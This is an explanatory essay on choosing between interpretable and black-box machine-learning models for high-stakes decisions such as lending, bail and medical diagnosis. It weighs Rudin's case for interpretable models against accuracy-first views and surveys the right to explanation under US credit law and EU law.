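# When to trust complex machine-learning models in high-stakes decisions: rules of thumb and the evidence for them

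## The choice between a readable model and a more complex one

A predictive model is a formula that uses facts about a case to make a forecast, such as the chance that a borrower will default, that a defendant will be arrested again, or that a shadow on a scan is cancer. In machine learning, a computer works out the formula from past cases. Some of these formulas are short enough to fit on an index card, while others contain millions of numbers and nobody can follow them from input to output. People who lend money, set bail or treat patients can often choose between the two kinds, and the developers of the complex one usually claim that it is more accurate. The rules of thumb that follow are for deciding whether to believe that claim and what to do if it is true.

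### Training, testing and high stakes

Suppose a bank has records of 10,000 past loans, each marked as repaid or defaulted. Its developers set aside 2,000 and train a model on the other 8,000. The model is a formula, and a program adjusts it until its forecasts match the known outcomes as closely as its form allows. The developers then test it on the 2,000 loans they set aside, because a flexible formula can fit accidents in the training records as well as real patterns. This is called overfitting, and an overfitted model does well on old cases and worse on new ones.

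The 2,000 loans still come from the same bank and years. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) calls this sort of test internal validation, and reserves the term external validation for tests on data from a different place, period or setting.

Governments have had to define high-stakes decisions, although no sharp line separates them from the rest. The White House budget director, Vought (2025), ordered US agencies in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact AI". *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, by the head of the federal personnel office, Kupor (2026), quotes the test, under which an AI output is high-impact if it is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant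 effect on such things as civil rights, health and safety, or access to credit, housing and jobs. A human signature at the end does not by itself exempt a system, because the test is whether the official's own judgment or the output justified the decision. Colorado's revised AI law covers many of the same areas, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026): employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and essential government services.

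Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) say in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that there is little need for a readable model in advertising, or in tasks where a person can check and correct the output, such as tracing the chambers of the heart on a scan.

### Two ways to be a black box

A black box is a model whose calculation people cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes two reasons for this: the model is too complicated, or it is proprietary and its owner keeps the formula secret. A deep neural network is an example of the first, because it passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic and no one can hold the whole computation in mind, even if they can see every number.

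Rudin uses COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, as an example of a model that is secret but not complex. Experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could read the formula if the company published it. Researchers know which inputs a complicated public model uses and can test it freely, but they may be unable to run even one test case on a secret model. Publishing a complex model would not make it simpler. Some models are both secret and complex, and sellers have a motive to make them that way because outsiders can reconstruct a simple formula more easily.

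### Four readable forms

An interpretable model is one whose designers have restricted its form so that users can follow how it reaches each prediction. Four forms are common for tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns with meaningful fields such as age or income. An invented loan applicant can serve as an example. She has missed two payments in the past two years, spends 45% of her income on debts and has held her job for four years.

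A point score adds up a few small whole numbers. For example, a loan score might give 3 points for two or more missed payments, 2 points if debts take over 40% of income, and 1 point for less than a year in the job, and predict default at a total of 4 or more. An applicant with two missed payments and debts that take half their income would score at least 5, so the score would predict default. Doctors use many scores of this kind. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one that screens for sleep apnea with five yes-or-no questions about age, blood pressure, weight and sex.

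A rule list is a chain of if-then statements, and the first one that fits decides the case. For example, a list for loan applicants might predict default if the applicant has missed three or more payments. If not, it still predicts default if debts take over 40% of the applicant's income and the applicant has been in their job for less than a year. Otherwise, it predicts repayment.

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question, and a sparse tree has only a few. For example, a tree for predicting loan default might start with whether debts take up more than 40% of the applicant's income. If they do, the tree predicts default when the applicant has missed two or more payments; if not, the threshold is three.

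A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up one curve per input, so that anyone can draw each curve and inspect it. In symbols,

log-odds of default = b + f₁(missed payments) + f₂(debt share) + f₃(years in job),

where the log-odds is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), p is the probability of default and b is a starting value. Let b be −2.5. Reading the applicant's values off the three curves gives, say, +0.9, +0.8 and −0.2. The total is −1.0, which converts to a probability of 1/(1 + e^1.0), or about 27%. A GAM can bend where a point score can only step: the debt curve might stay flat up to 30% of income and then climb.

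A loan officer can see exactly where these models differ on the same woman. The rule list requires a third missed payment or a new job, while the point score already penalizes the second missed payment. A readable model can still be wrong. Rudin and colleagues write that interpretable models let users decide whether to trust them, and users may well decide not to.

### A matter of degree, and of audience

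Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that the word "interpretable" covers several properties. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each part has a meaning of its own. The point score above is both. A GAM with forty curves is only decomposable, since a reader can study any one curve but cannot add up forty in her head. A model can lose any of these properties as it grows, so a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a small neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares interpretable models, limits the depth of its decision trees for that reason.

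The choice also depends on who needs to understand the model. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025) summarizes Zhou and Danks's argument that a model is interpretable only for someone in particular, and that engineers, users and the people affected want different things from it.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. In the main comparison, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, and the presentations differed only in whether the model used two inputs or eight and whether its formula was visible. People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, while those who saw the eight-input formula did worse than people who saw no formula.

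Participants then saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced because it added $350,000 per bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. The likely cause is information overload, because the difference almost vanished when the researchers pointed out the odd layout. This is evidence against assuming that a visible formula helps people catch mistakes. However, the participants were online workers pricing apartments, so the result may not apply to a doctor who uses one score every day.

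### Explanations after the fact

Sellers of black-box models often offer a post hoc explanation alongside the prediction, which is an account of the model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. If a neural network turned down the loan applicant, such a method might vary her details slightly, measure how the output changed, and report that her missed payments counted most. An interpretable model doesn't need a separate method because its own calculation is the explanation.

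Part of Rudin's objection is that an explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it, so the explanation must be wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time misdescribes it in one case out of ten. Even full agreement on outputs would not show that the explanation and the model produce them in the same way. The news organization ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a formula that uses race can approximate one that doesn't.

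Lipton also warns that such explanations can be plausible but misleading, but sees more use in them because they can provide real information without reducing predictive performance. They are also the only kind people can give for their own decisions, since nobody can show how their brain made them.

### What "more accurate" means

A claim that one model is more accurate than another can refer to at least three measures. The table below gives two models' invented forecasts for eight borrowers. Model B's forecasts are double Model A's.

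| Borrower | What happened | Model A: chance of default | Model B: chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | repaid | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | repaid | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | repaid | 15% | 30% |
| 4 | repaid | 20% | 40% |
| 5 | defaulted | 30% | 60% |
| 6 | repaid | 35% | 70% |
| 7 | repaid | 40% | 80% |
| 8 | defaulted | 45% | 90% |

The error rate is the share of yes-or-no predictions that turn out wrong, and it depends on the cutoff the bank chooses. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is 50% or more. With Model A, it refuses nobody and loses money on the two borrowers who default. With Model B, it refuses borrowers 5 to 8, two of whom would have repaid. Both models make two errors in eight, so their error rate is the same 25% even though their errors have different consequences.

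AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table has two defaulters and six repayers, which makes twelve pairs. Borrower 8 ranks above all six repayers and borrower 5 above four of them, so the AUC is 10/12, or 0.83. Both models have the same AUC because doubling every figure doesn't change the order. AUC also ignores the consequences of each kind of error, and Van Calster and colleagues stress that no AUC value marks where a model becomes useful.

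Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of people a 10% risk of an event, about 10 in 100 of them will have it. Model A's forecasts average 25%, which matches the share of borrowers who defaulted. Model B's average 50%, twice that share. Eight borrowers are far too few to check calibration reliably. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a suggested minimum of 200 people with the event and 200 without.

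Two British models of ten-year heart risk had nearly equal AUCs in a test on two million patients, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. Choosing by AUC alone would have favored NICE Framingham, but it overestimated risk and would have led to overtreatment. With treatment starting at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 206 for NICE Framingham.

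### Two ways to choose wrongly

One mistake is to accept a black box that brings no gain or hides a fault. COMPAS seems to bring no gain. Rudin compares it with a rule list that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and anyone with more than three prior offenses. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two have similar error rates. But COMPAS can require more than 130 inputs, which staff type in. If they mistype 1% of entries, independently, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130).

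Rudin cites a neural network for reading chest X-rays as an example of a model with a hidden fault. Its developers noticed that it was picking up on the word "portable" in the images, which describes the X-ray machine, not the patient's lungs. Such a model can score well at one hospital and fail at another with different equipment. Rudin concedes that a post hoc explanation would also have exposed this fault, so the example is a stronger argument against using a black box without examining it than against using one at all.

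The opposite mistake is to reject a black box that would have prevented harm. Imagine a screening program for 10,000 people, 200 of whom have a cancer. A readable model finds 150 of the cancers and a black box finds 170, with the same number of false alarms. Choosing the readable model leaves 20 more people undiagnosed, and nothing in their records will show that another model would have found their cancers. Lipton warns of this danger when he writes that the wish for transparency may be only institutional bias against new methods.

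Rudin and colleagues reply that the dilemma is usually false. They argue that the choice between an accurate robot surgeon that nobody understands and a less accurate human one disappears once someone builds a robot surgeon that people can understand. This depends on whether someone can build it, so much of the dispute is about whether an equally accurate readable model exists for the task at hand. One proposed rule, the interpretability default, is to assume that such a model exists until a serious search has failed to find one.

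Avoiding both mistakes means settling six questions. They come in this order because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Is the person affected owed reasons that a black box cannot give?
2. Are there signs in advance that a simple model will do?
3. How large is the accuracy gap, that is, the difference in performance between the black box and the best interpretable model for the same task on the same unseen data?
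4. What is that gap worth in loans repaid, crimes avoided or illnesses caught?
5. Is the black box's measured accuracy real, and will it last in the place where people will use it?
6. Which of its single outputs can a decision-maker rely on, and which need a second look?

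## Which side has to prove its case

A hospital considering a black-box model often has no interpretable model to compare it with. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, complains that many researchers never try to build one because they assume it would be less accurate. The hospital then has to choose without knowing the accuracy gap, so its choice depends largely on which side it expects to provide the evidence. Rudin would put the burden of proof on the seller of the black box. Her opponents think a black box is justified once tests show that it works, even if no one has looked for a simpler model.

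### A ban and a reporting rule

Rudin proposes two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stronger one bans deploying a black box when an interpretable model with the same performance exists. A company that sold one anyway would be guilty of something like false advertising. The weaker one requires anyone who introduces a black box to publish how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The company would then have to try interpretable methods, and buyers could judge whether the gain in accuracy is worth the loss of interpretability.

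A critic can prove that a seller has violated the ban by producing one readable model that does as well as the seller's, but the seller can never prove compliance, because failing to find such a model doesn't show that none exists. The interpretability default avoids this problem by requiring a serious search instead of a proof.

The reporting rule is easier to enforce, since an inspector only has to check that the figures were reported. But the company runs the comparison, and it gains if the readable model does badly. Rudin describes the same problem in academic research. Reviewers often reject papers that report small gains, which tempts authors to tune their own method carefully and the competing methods poorly. She expects the risk of criticism to make companies more careful, but this works only if outsiders can get the data and repeat the comparison.

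She puts the burden of proof on the seller mostly because of incentives. A company can charge for each prediction without paying for the wrong ones, and a complicated secret formula protects its income. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google showed air-quality readings from a company called BreezoMeter, whose proprietary model rated the air as good while people were finding ash on their cars. The US government's free air-quality index would have given a reliable answer. Outsiders can't tell what went wrong with the model, so the episode is evidence against secrecy more than against complexity.

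### Grounds for the presumption

Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, make the boldest version of the claim behind the default, that you can "pretty much always find an accurate-yet-interpretable model", even in place of a deep neural network. In her own article, Rudin more cautiously reports that she has not yet met a high-stakes task that needs a complete black box, despite having worked on many in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance. She allows that such tasks may exist.

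A record like that is some evidence, but weaker than it seems. If someone tried 20 tasks drawn at random and found a good readable model for every one, the true share of tasks without such a model could still be as high as 14%. At that rate, a run of 20 successes would happen about one time in twenty (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). Rudin's tasks were also not drawn at random, and she runs a laboratory that specializes in building these models, so her success doesn't mean that a hospital's own analysts would manage it.

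She also argues that readability can raise accuracy. In New York she helped the power company use records dating back to the 1890s to predict which manholes would catch fire or explode. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came from showing simple models to the engineers and correcting the data after they objected. In Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes* (2023), she recalls that one model relied on the number of neutral cables. The engineers said that this made no sense, and the team then found a flaw in the database. This is one team member's recollection of one project, and a black box might also have improved with the cleaned data. But the team looked for this flaw only after people saw the neutral cables in the model.

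A credit-scoring contest in 2018 shows how a presumption affects what people build. The organizers, who included the credit-score company FICO, didn't expect an interpretable model to be possible, so they told entrants to make a black box that predicted default and then to explain it. Rudin and her collaborators instead submitted an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and it won a prize. She reports no difference in performance between the interpretable and black-box approaches on these data.

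Rudin also argues that when data are noisy, many different models often perform about equally well, and that some of them are likely to be simple.

Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more work and more knowledge of the field, and that many organizations have nobody trained to build them. Finding the best one can be a very hard computing problem, while a black box is much easier if the data are clean and complete. She also concedes that the ban could drive companies away from work that would benefit society if regulators applied it too broadly. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for a model that they then release to the public, but this leaves open who would pay.

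Her claim also depends on a broad definition of "interpretable" that varies by field. For images, it includes neural networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. A broader definition makes the default easier to satisfy but guarantees less. For example, a user can check such a network's comparisons but can't work through its arithmetic, as they could with a point score.

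In AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin still holds that noise makes complex models unnecessary for many loan, crime and health predictions. But she says nobody yet knows what interpretability would mean for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It therefore means little to presume that these models have interpretable alternatives.

### Accuracy first

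The opposite presumption is at least as common. When the US military research agency DARPA announced a program on explainable AI in 2016, it described an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability (quoted in *Data over dialogue*, 2025). *Data over dialogue* adds that restricting a model's form is often observed to reduce accuracy. Rudin points out that DARPA illustrated the tension with a chart that was not based on data and had no units on its axes. She also questions whether it is fair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. Her objections discredit the chart, but complex models may still be more accurate on a given task.

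The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that careful testing for accuracy matters more than explanation where causal knowledge is limited, as it often is in medicine. He called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". People expect experts to explain their recommendations. He argues that structural engineers can do this because they understand the causes they work with, but doctors often lack that understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and why lithium stabilizes mood is still uncertain. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would prevent a cancer from returning, and it took clinical trials to show that the theory was false.

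London wants regulators to limit each system to the task on which it has proved accurate, and wants trials against standard care before hospitals adopt it. The trials matter for the comparison with drugs, which *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) calls misguided. When a drug's mechanism is unknown, trials have usually shown that patients do better on it. The comparison therefore supports a black box that has passed a similar trial, but gives much less support to one that its developers have tested only on stored records.

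Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network for predicting pneumonia deaths, the most accurate model they had, ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Asthmatics in the records did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra care saved many of them. But a hospital that used the ranking to decide whom to send home would have put asthmatics in danger. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and change the asthma term.

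London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under current practice, which is what it had learned to do, and that the mistake would be to use it to answer a different question. This is correct, but somebody has to notice that the questions differ. Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed its accuracy, because the asthmatics in those records also received intensive care. A trial might have revealed the problem, but only after patients had come to harm. Anyone who could read the asthma term could have caught it beforehand.

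Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) argue in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that a preference for the most accurate black box may itself be a "lethal prejudice", London's phrase for the opposite preference. Patients benefit from a prediction only if doctors interpret it well and act on it. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease. A black box detects 900 of them and doctors act on 80% of its warnings, so 720 get treatment. A readable model detects only 850, but doctors act on 90% of its warnings, so 765 get treatment. These rates are invented, and the real ones could favor the black box. In the apartment-pricing experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see the formula were sometimes worse at correcting its mistakes. The argument therefore supports measuring how doctors use each model rather than assuming that the readable one will help more patients.

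### Reliability as grounds for trust

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of why a doctor may believe a result that nobody can explain. They call it computational reliabilism. A doctor who uses a program to calculate chemotherapy doses is justified in trusting a dose if the program is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can show this:

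- comparisons of its output with known solutions and with experimental data;
- checks that its results don't depend on some artificial feature of the model;
- a record of where similar systems have succeeded and failed;
- the judgment of experts in the field.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. They begin with the point that a justified belief in a result does not settle what to do about it. In their example, an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups could say that they were putting safety first. Reliability is therefore necessary for acting on a result but not sufficient.

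Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency can't do what its supporters want. If a second algorithm explains the first, they ask why anyone should trust the second. This is a good objection to post hoc explanations, and Rudin makes a similar one herself, but it doesn't apply to a rule list or a point score, which needs no second algorithm. Their only objection to Rudin's actual proposal is that building interpretable algorithms might defeat the purpose of having AI. That assumes interpretable models are less capable, which is the point in dispute. They are also willing to count transparency as one more sign of reliability, so on their own theory a readable model has an advantage over a black box that has done equally well in tests.

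The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 against making interpretability a goal at all. People usually want it for another purpose, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, and there may be other ways to achieve that. For example, a bank worried about discrimination can compare how often its model refuses equally creditworthy applicants from different groups, without reading the formula. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, identifies two such purposes in medicine: making sure that a model works beyond the cases it learned from, and helping doctors and machines decide well together. If a hospital that prefers readable models by default can say why it wants readability, it can also consider whether a test would serve the same purpose. But as the asthma case shows, testing can miss problems that nobody thought to check for.

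Doshi-Velez and Kim argue similarly in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) that a system needs no explanation if its errors have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem so well and tested the system so thoroughly in real use that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples include ad servers, the sorting of mail by postal code and aircraft collision avoidance. They consider explanation necessary when the formal problem is incomplete, meaning it leaves out something people care about. They distinguish this from uncertainty, which a developer can measure and report, for example by giving a patient's risk of dying as 10% to 14%. The problem would still be incomplete if the hospital really wanted to know who would die without intensive care.

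The exemption for well-tested systems is harder to accept. Rudin and colleagues object that even a very reliable self-driving car is a problem if its vision system fails, the car crashes and nobody can find out why. Testing can still reduce the need for an explanation without removing it. The exemption is easier to justify for collision avoidance, which has a narrow task and a long record, than for a hospital's new risk score, which may have neither.

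### The AI surgeon

On February 20, 2020, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked his Twitter readers to imagine having cancer and choosing between two surgeons. One is a black-box AI that can't explain how it works but cures 90% of its patients, and the other is a human who cures 80%. He asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal (quoted in *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*).

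Banning the black-box surgeon in Hinton's example would mean ten fewer cures in every hundred patients, and on the facts he gives, it is hard to see why anyone would ban it. But Rudin's ban would not apply here, because it forbids a black box only where an equally good interpretable model exists, and the alternative Hinton offers is a human surgeon who cures fewer patients. His example shows why it would be wrong to ban all black boxes, which Rudin does not propose.

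Rudin and colleagues propose building a robot surgeon that people can understand. They see no reason to expect it to perform worse than a black-box one, because interpretable neural networks have matched black boxes on difficult image-recognition tests. However, recognizing what is in a photograph is very different from operating on a person. Their argument is a good reason to fund the development of such a robot, but it does little to help a patient who needs surgery this month, because nobody has built one yet.

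The AI researcher Kate Crawford raised the separate problem of how the AI's failures are distributed. Suppose it learned mostly from white men and does worse on everyone else. If 70% of patients resemble those it learned from and it cures 96% of them, it can cure only 76% of the rest and still average 90% (0.7 × 96 + 0.3 × 76 = 90). If the human cures 80% of both groups, patients in the smaller group would do better with the human. The Spanish-language article *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética* similarly makes the choice between AI and human depend on how complex the cancer is and how typical the patient is. These are reasons to ask for cure rates by type of patient, which a hospital can collect even for a black box. A readable model helps more when patients differ in a relevant way that nobody thought to record.

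Hinton's thought experiment also assumes that the 90% figure is correct, whereas a real buyer has only an estimate, often from the seller. Rudin and colleagues mention a model used in fertility treatment whose reported AUC was too high because the test included many obvious cases. So the thought experiment supports putting accuracy first only when someone has established the model's accuracy, which London also requires.

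### When to stop looking

A failed search for an accurate simple model is stronger evidence that none exists when the search method is good. Rudin and colleagues give an example from a standard test problem for decision trees. CART, a method from 1984, picks one question at a time and never revisits earlier choices. It produced a tree with 16 end points that was right on 69% of new cases. GOSDT, a newer method that looks for the best tree as a whole, found one with 9 end points that was right on 73%. A team that had stopped at CART would have attributed the lower accuracy to decision trees rather than to its search method.

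When methods like GOSDT fail to find a good enough tree, they can also prove that no tree strikes a better balance between size and errors on the training data, given the inputs and the penalty set for each extra end point. A GAM might still do well, or a tree with an input that nobody had thought of. In 2021, these methods could handle thousands of records and tens of yes-or-no inputs in about ten minutes, but had difficulty with much larger problems.

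A small calculation can make "until shown otherwise" more exact. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and none of the writers above proposes it. Let p be the chance that an equally accurate interpretable rival exists, and d the chance that a search finds it if it does. The search succeeds with probability p × d, so it is worth doing when

p × d × benefit of having the rival > cost of the search.

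If the search fails, the chance that a rival exists falls to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose that 80 of 100 tasks have a rival, so p = 0.8. A search with d = 0.7 finds 56 of these rivals and fails on the other 44 tasks. Of those 44 tasks, 24 (about 55%) have a rival that the search missed. So after one fairly good search has failed, a rival is still slightly more likely than not. Now suppose that having the rival is worth $500,000 to a hospital and each search costs $150,000.

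| Searches that have failed | Chance that a rival exists | Chance that the next search finds it | Expected benefit of the next search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 56% | $280,000 |
| 1 | 55% | 38% | $191,000 |
| 2 | 26% | 19% | $93,000 |
| 3 | 10% | 7% | $34,000 |

The hospital should search twice and then stop, because a third search would cost more than its expected benefit. If the rival were worth $2 million, a third search would also be worth its cost. If the rival were worth only $200,000, the expected benefit of the first search would be $112,000, which is less than the search would cost. This fits Rudin's view that an interpretable model is rarely worth the effort in advertising.

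The result depends heavily on d. If the search is half-hearted and d is only 0.2, a failure lowers the chance of a rival only from 80% to 76%, so it is very weak evidence. The main weakness of the reporting rule is that a seller who would rather not find a rival has an incentive to search this way. The table also assumes that the second search is as strong as the first. Running the same program on the same data again would add almost no evidence, so a second attempt needs a different kind of model, better inputs or other people.

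The two sides differ mainly in the starting value of p. Rudin would set it high for almost any high-stakes task, while someone who shares DARPA's view would set it low. With p = 0.2 and d = 0.3, the chance of success is 6%, and the search is worthwhile only if the rival is worth at least about 17 times the cost of the search. A single default for all tasks therefore makes little sense, and a buyer needs a way to estimate p for each task.

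The harm done by a search also depends on whether the black box is used in the meantime. A hospital with 1,000 cancer patients a year would lose 100 cures if it kept Hinton's AI surgeon out of the operating room during a year-long search, but none if it used the AI while the search went on. The default can therefore require a search and still allow the black box to be used during it, provided that the black box has already been tested in the way London asks. The risk is that once the hospital has paid for the black box and grown used to it, nobody will finish the search.

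## When the person affected is owed reasons

Before a bank compares the accuracy of two models, it should find out whether it owes applicants reasons and whether the black box can supply them. If the bank owes reasons that the black box can't supply, extra accuracy doesn't help, and the bank needs an interpretable model or a human decision. Checking is also easy, since reading a regulation takes less work than building a second model.

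### The moral case for reasons

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people need explanations to look after their own interests in institutions that have power over them and that they can't easily leave. She calls this informed self-advocacy, which includes making their case to the decision-maker and adapting their behavior to the rules. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because the applicant's file lists two missed payments that belong to someone with the same name. She needs to know that missed payments were the reason before she can dispute the record. An applicant refused because of heavy debts likewise needs to know the reason so that she can pay some off before applying again.

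Vredenburgh defends a right to causal explanations of how an institution's rules led to a person's result, and to normative explanations of why the institution has those rules. Neither requires the person to follow the whole calculation. On her theory, a right also must not demand too great a sacrifice, so the argument for explanations is weaker where a black box would save many lives than where it would slightly raise a bank's profits.

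Other philosophers doubt that the right exists. *No right to an explanation* argues that people usually have no such right, even to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* argues that the explanations people want are very hard to get from automated systems, and proposes judging these systems by their outcomes instead. Outcomes are a good way to judge a whole system, but they help an individual less. If 100 of a bank's 10,000 files contain a serious error, an audit could still find that the model predicts well overall, and none of the 100 people affected would learn which entry to dispute.

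Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, accepts that some decisions need reasons but rejects a general rule that AI must be explainable. In Robbins's view, whether a decision needs reasons depends on its context and the harm it could do, not on whether a person or a machine makes it. Where reasons are necessary, Robbins argues, an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable. But an organization that knows them, such as a bank, could write them into an ordinary program without machine learning, so it should not leave such a decision to an opaque model.

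The catch is less of a problem for interpretable models. A bank may know that it can properly consider missed payments and debts without knowing how much weight each deserves. It can restrict a point score to those inputs and have a computer work out the points from past loans. People can also recognize a bad reason they would never have thought to list in advance, as Caruana's team did when they saw that a model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

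### Are human decisions any clearer?

Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold algorithms to a standard that people don't meet. They review evidence that much human decision-making is opaque too. For example, a loan officer might sincerely cite an applicant's debts when the applicant's accent made the difference. They still consider explanations of algorithmic decisions desirable, but think these should offer the sort of reasons people give each other rather than describe the algorithm's internal machinery.

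Psychological research supports part of this objection. Young (2022) describes work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people worry more about algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, states the objection in two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are, and if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency. Hill replies that the worry is that AI is opaque in a different way from people, not that it is more opaque. This is plausible because people have long experience of how other people go wrong. A hospital manager knows to watch for tired doctors, but would probably not guess that a neural network was reading the word "portable" on X-rays. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms, but only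 in two kinds of situation.

Even if the double standard is unfair, requiring reasons from people too would remove it, just as lowering the standard for machines would. The objection that this is a double standard is strongest against anyone who would reject a black box and then hand the decision to an official who gives no reasons.

### US credit law

As of December 2026, none of the rules in this section requires an interpretable model. Some require an explanation for the person affected, and others require only documentation.

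Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them they can ask for those reasons (US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*). Citing internal policies or saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires a lender's reasons to accurately describe the factors it actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. When a loan officer decides by judgment, the reasons must come from the facts that the officer actually reviewed. The commentary avoids the double standard by requiring the same modest kind of reason for decisions by people and by machines.

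The reason given to the person has to be the actual reason, not just a similar one. In one case, a bank refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident who earned enough, because the bank couldn't tell whether the income would continue. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) advised giving a reason like "unable to determine continuation or stability of income" rather than "insufficient income".

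Lenders' duty to give reasons for credit denials comes from Regulation B and has not changed, although the guidance on it recently has. The CFPB issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 about lenders that use complex models. The second confirmed that the duty applies equally to black boxes, including technology that lenders don't understand well enough to comply, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). The CFPB has since archived that circular, and its page for *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023) no longer shows the text.

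The CFPB also amended Regulation B in April 2026. Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* lists three main changes, none of which concerns the notice of reasons. The most important removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking policy that harmed a protected group more than others. National Law Review's *ECOA’s Safe Harbor* reports that the amendments took effect on July 21, 2026, and that a lawsuit against them continues.

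From January 1, 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose that they use AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). A bank can do all of this with a black box, because a list of inputs doesn't reveal how the model combined them.

### European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, also gives people a right to an explanation. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. An organization may make them only on certain grounds, such as the person's explicit consent, and in most cases must let the person ask for human review and contest the result. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

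The EU Court of Justice largely settled the matter on February 27, 2025, in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, case C-203/22. A phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet Austria assessed her credit automatically. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles by which the firm had used her data to reach the result. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula would not suffice, but it could be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the outcome. If the firm claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see.

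A lender can't avoid these rules simply by buying its scores from another company. In the earlier SCHUFA case, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Their makers must keep technical documentation, build in human oversight, and make the system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output. They do not have to provide a readable formula. Article 86 separately gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements.

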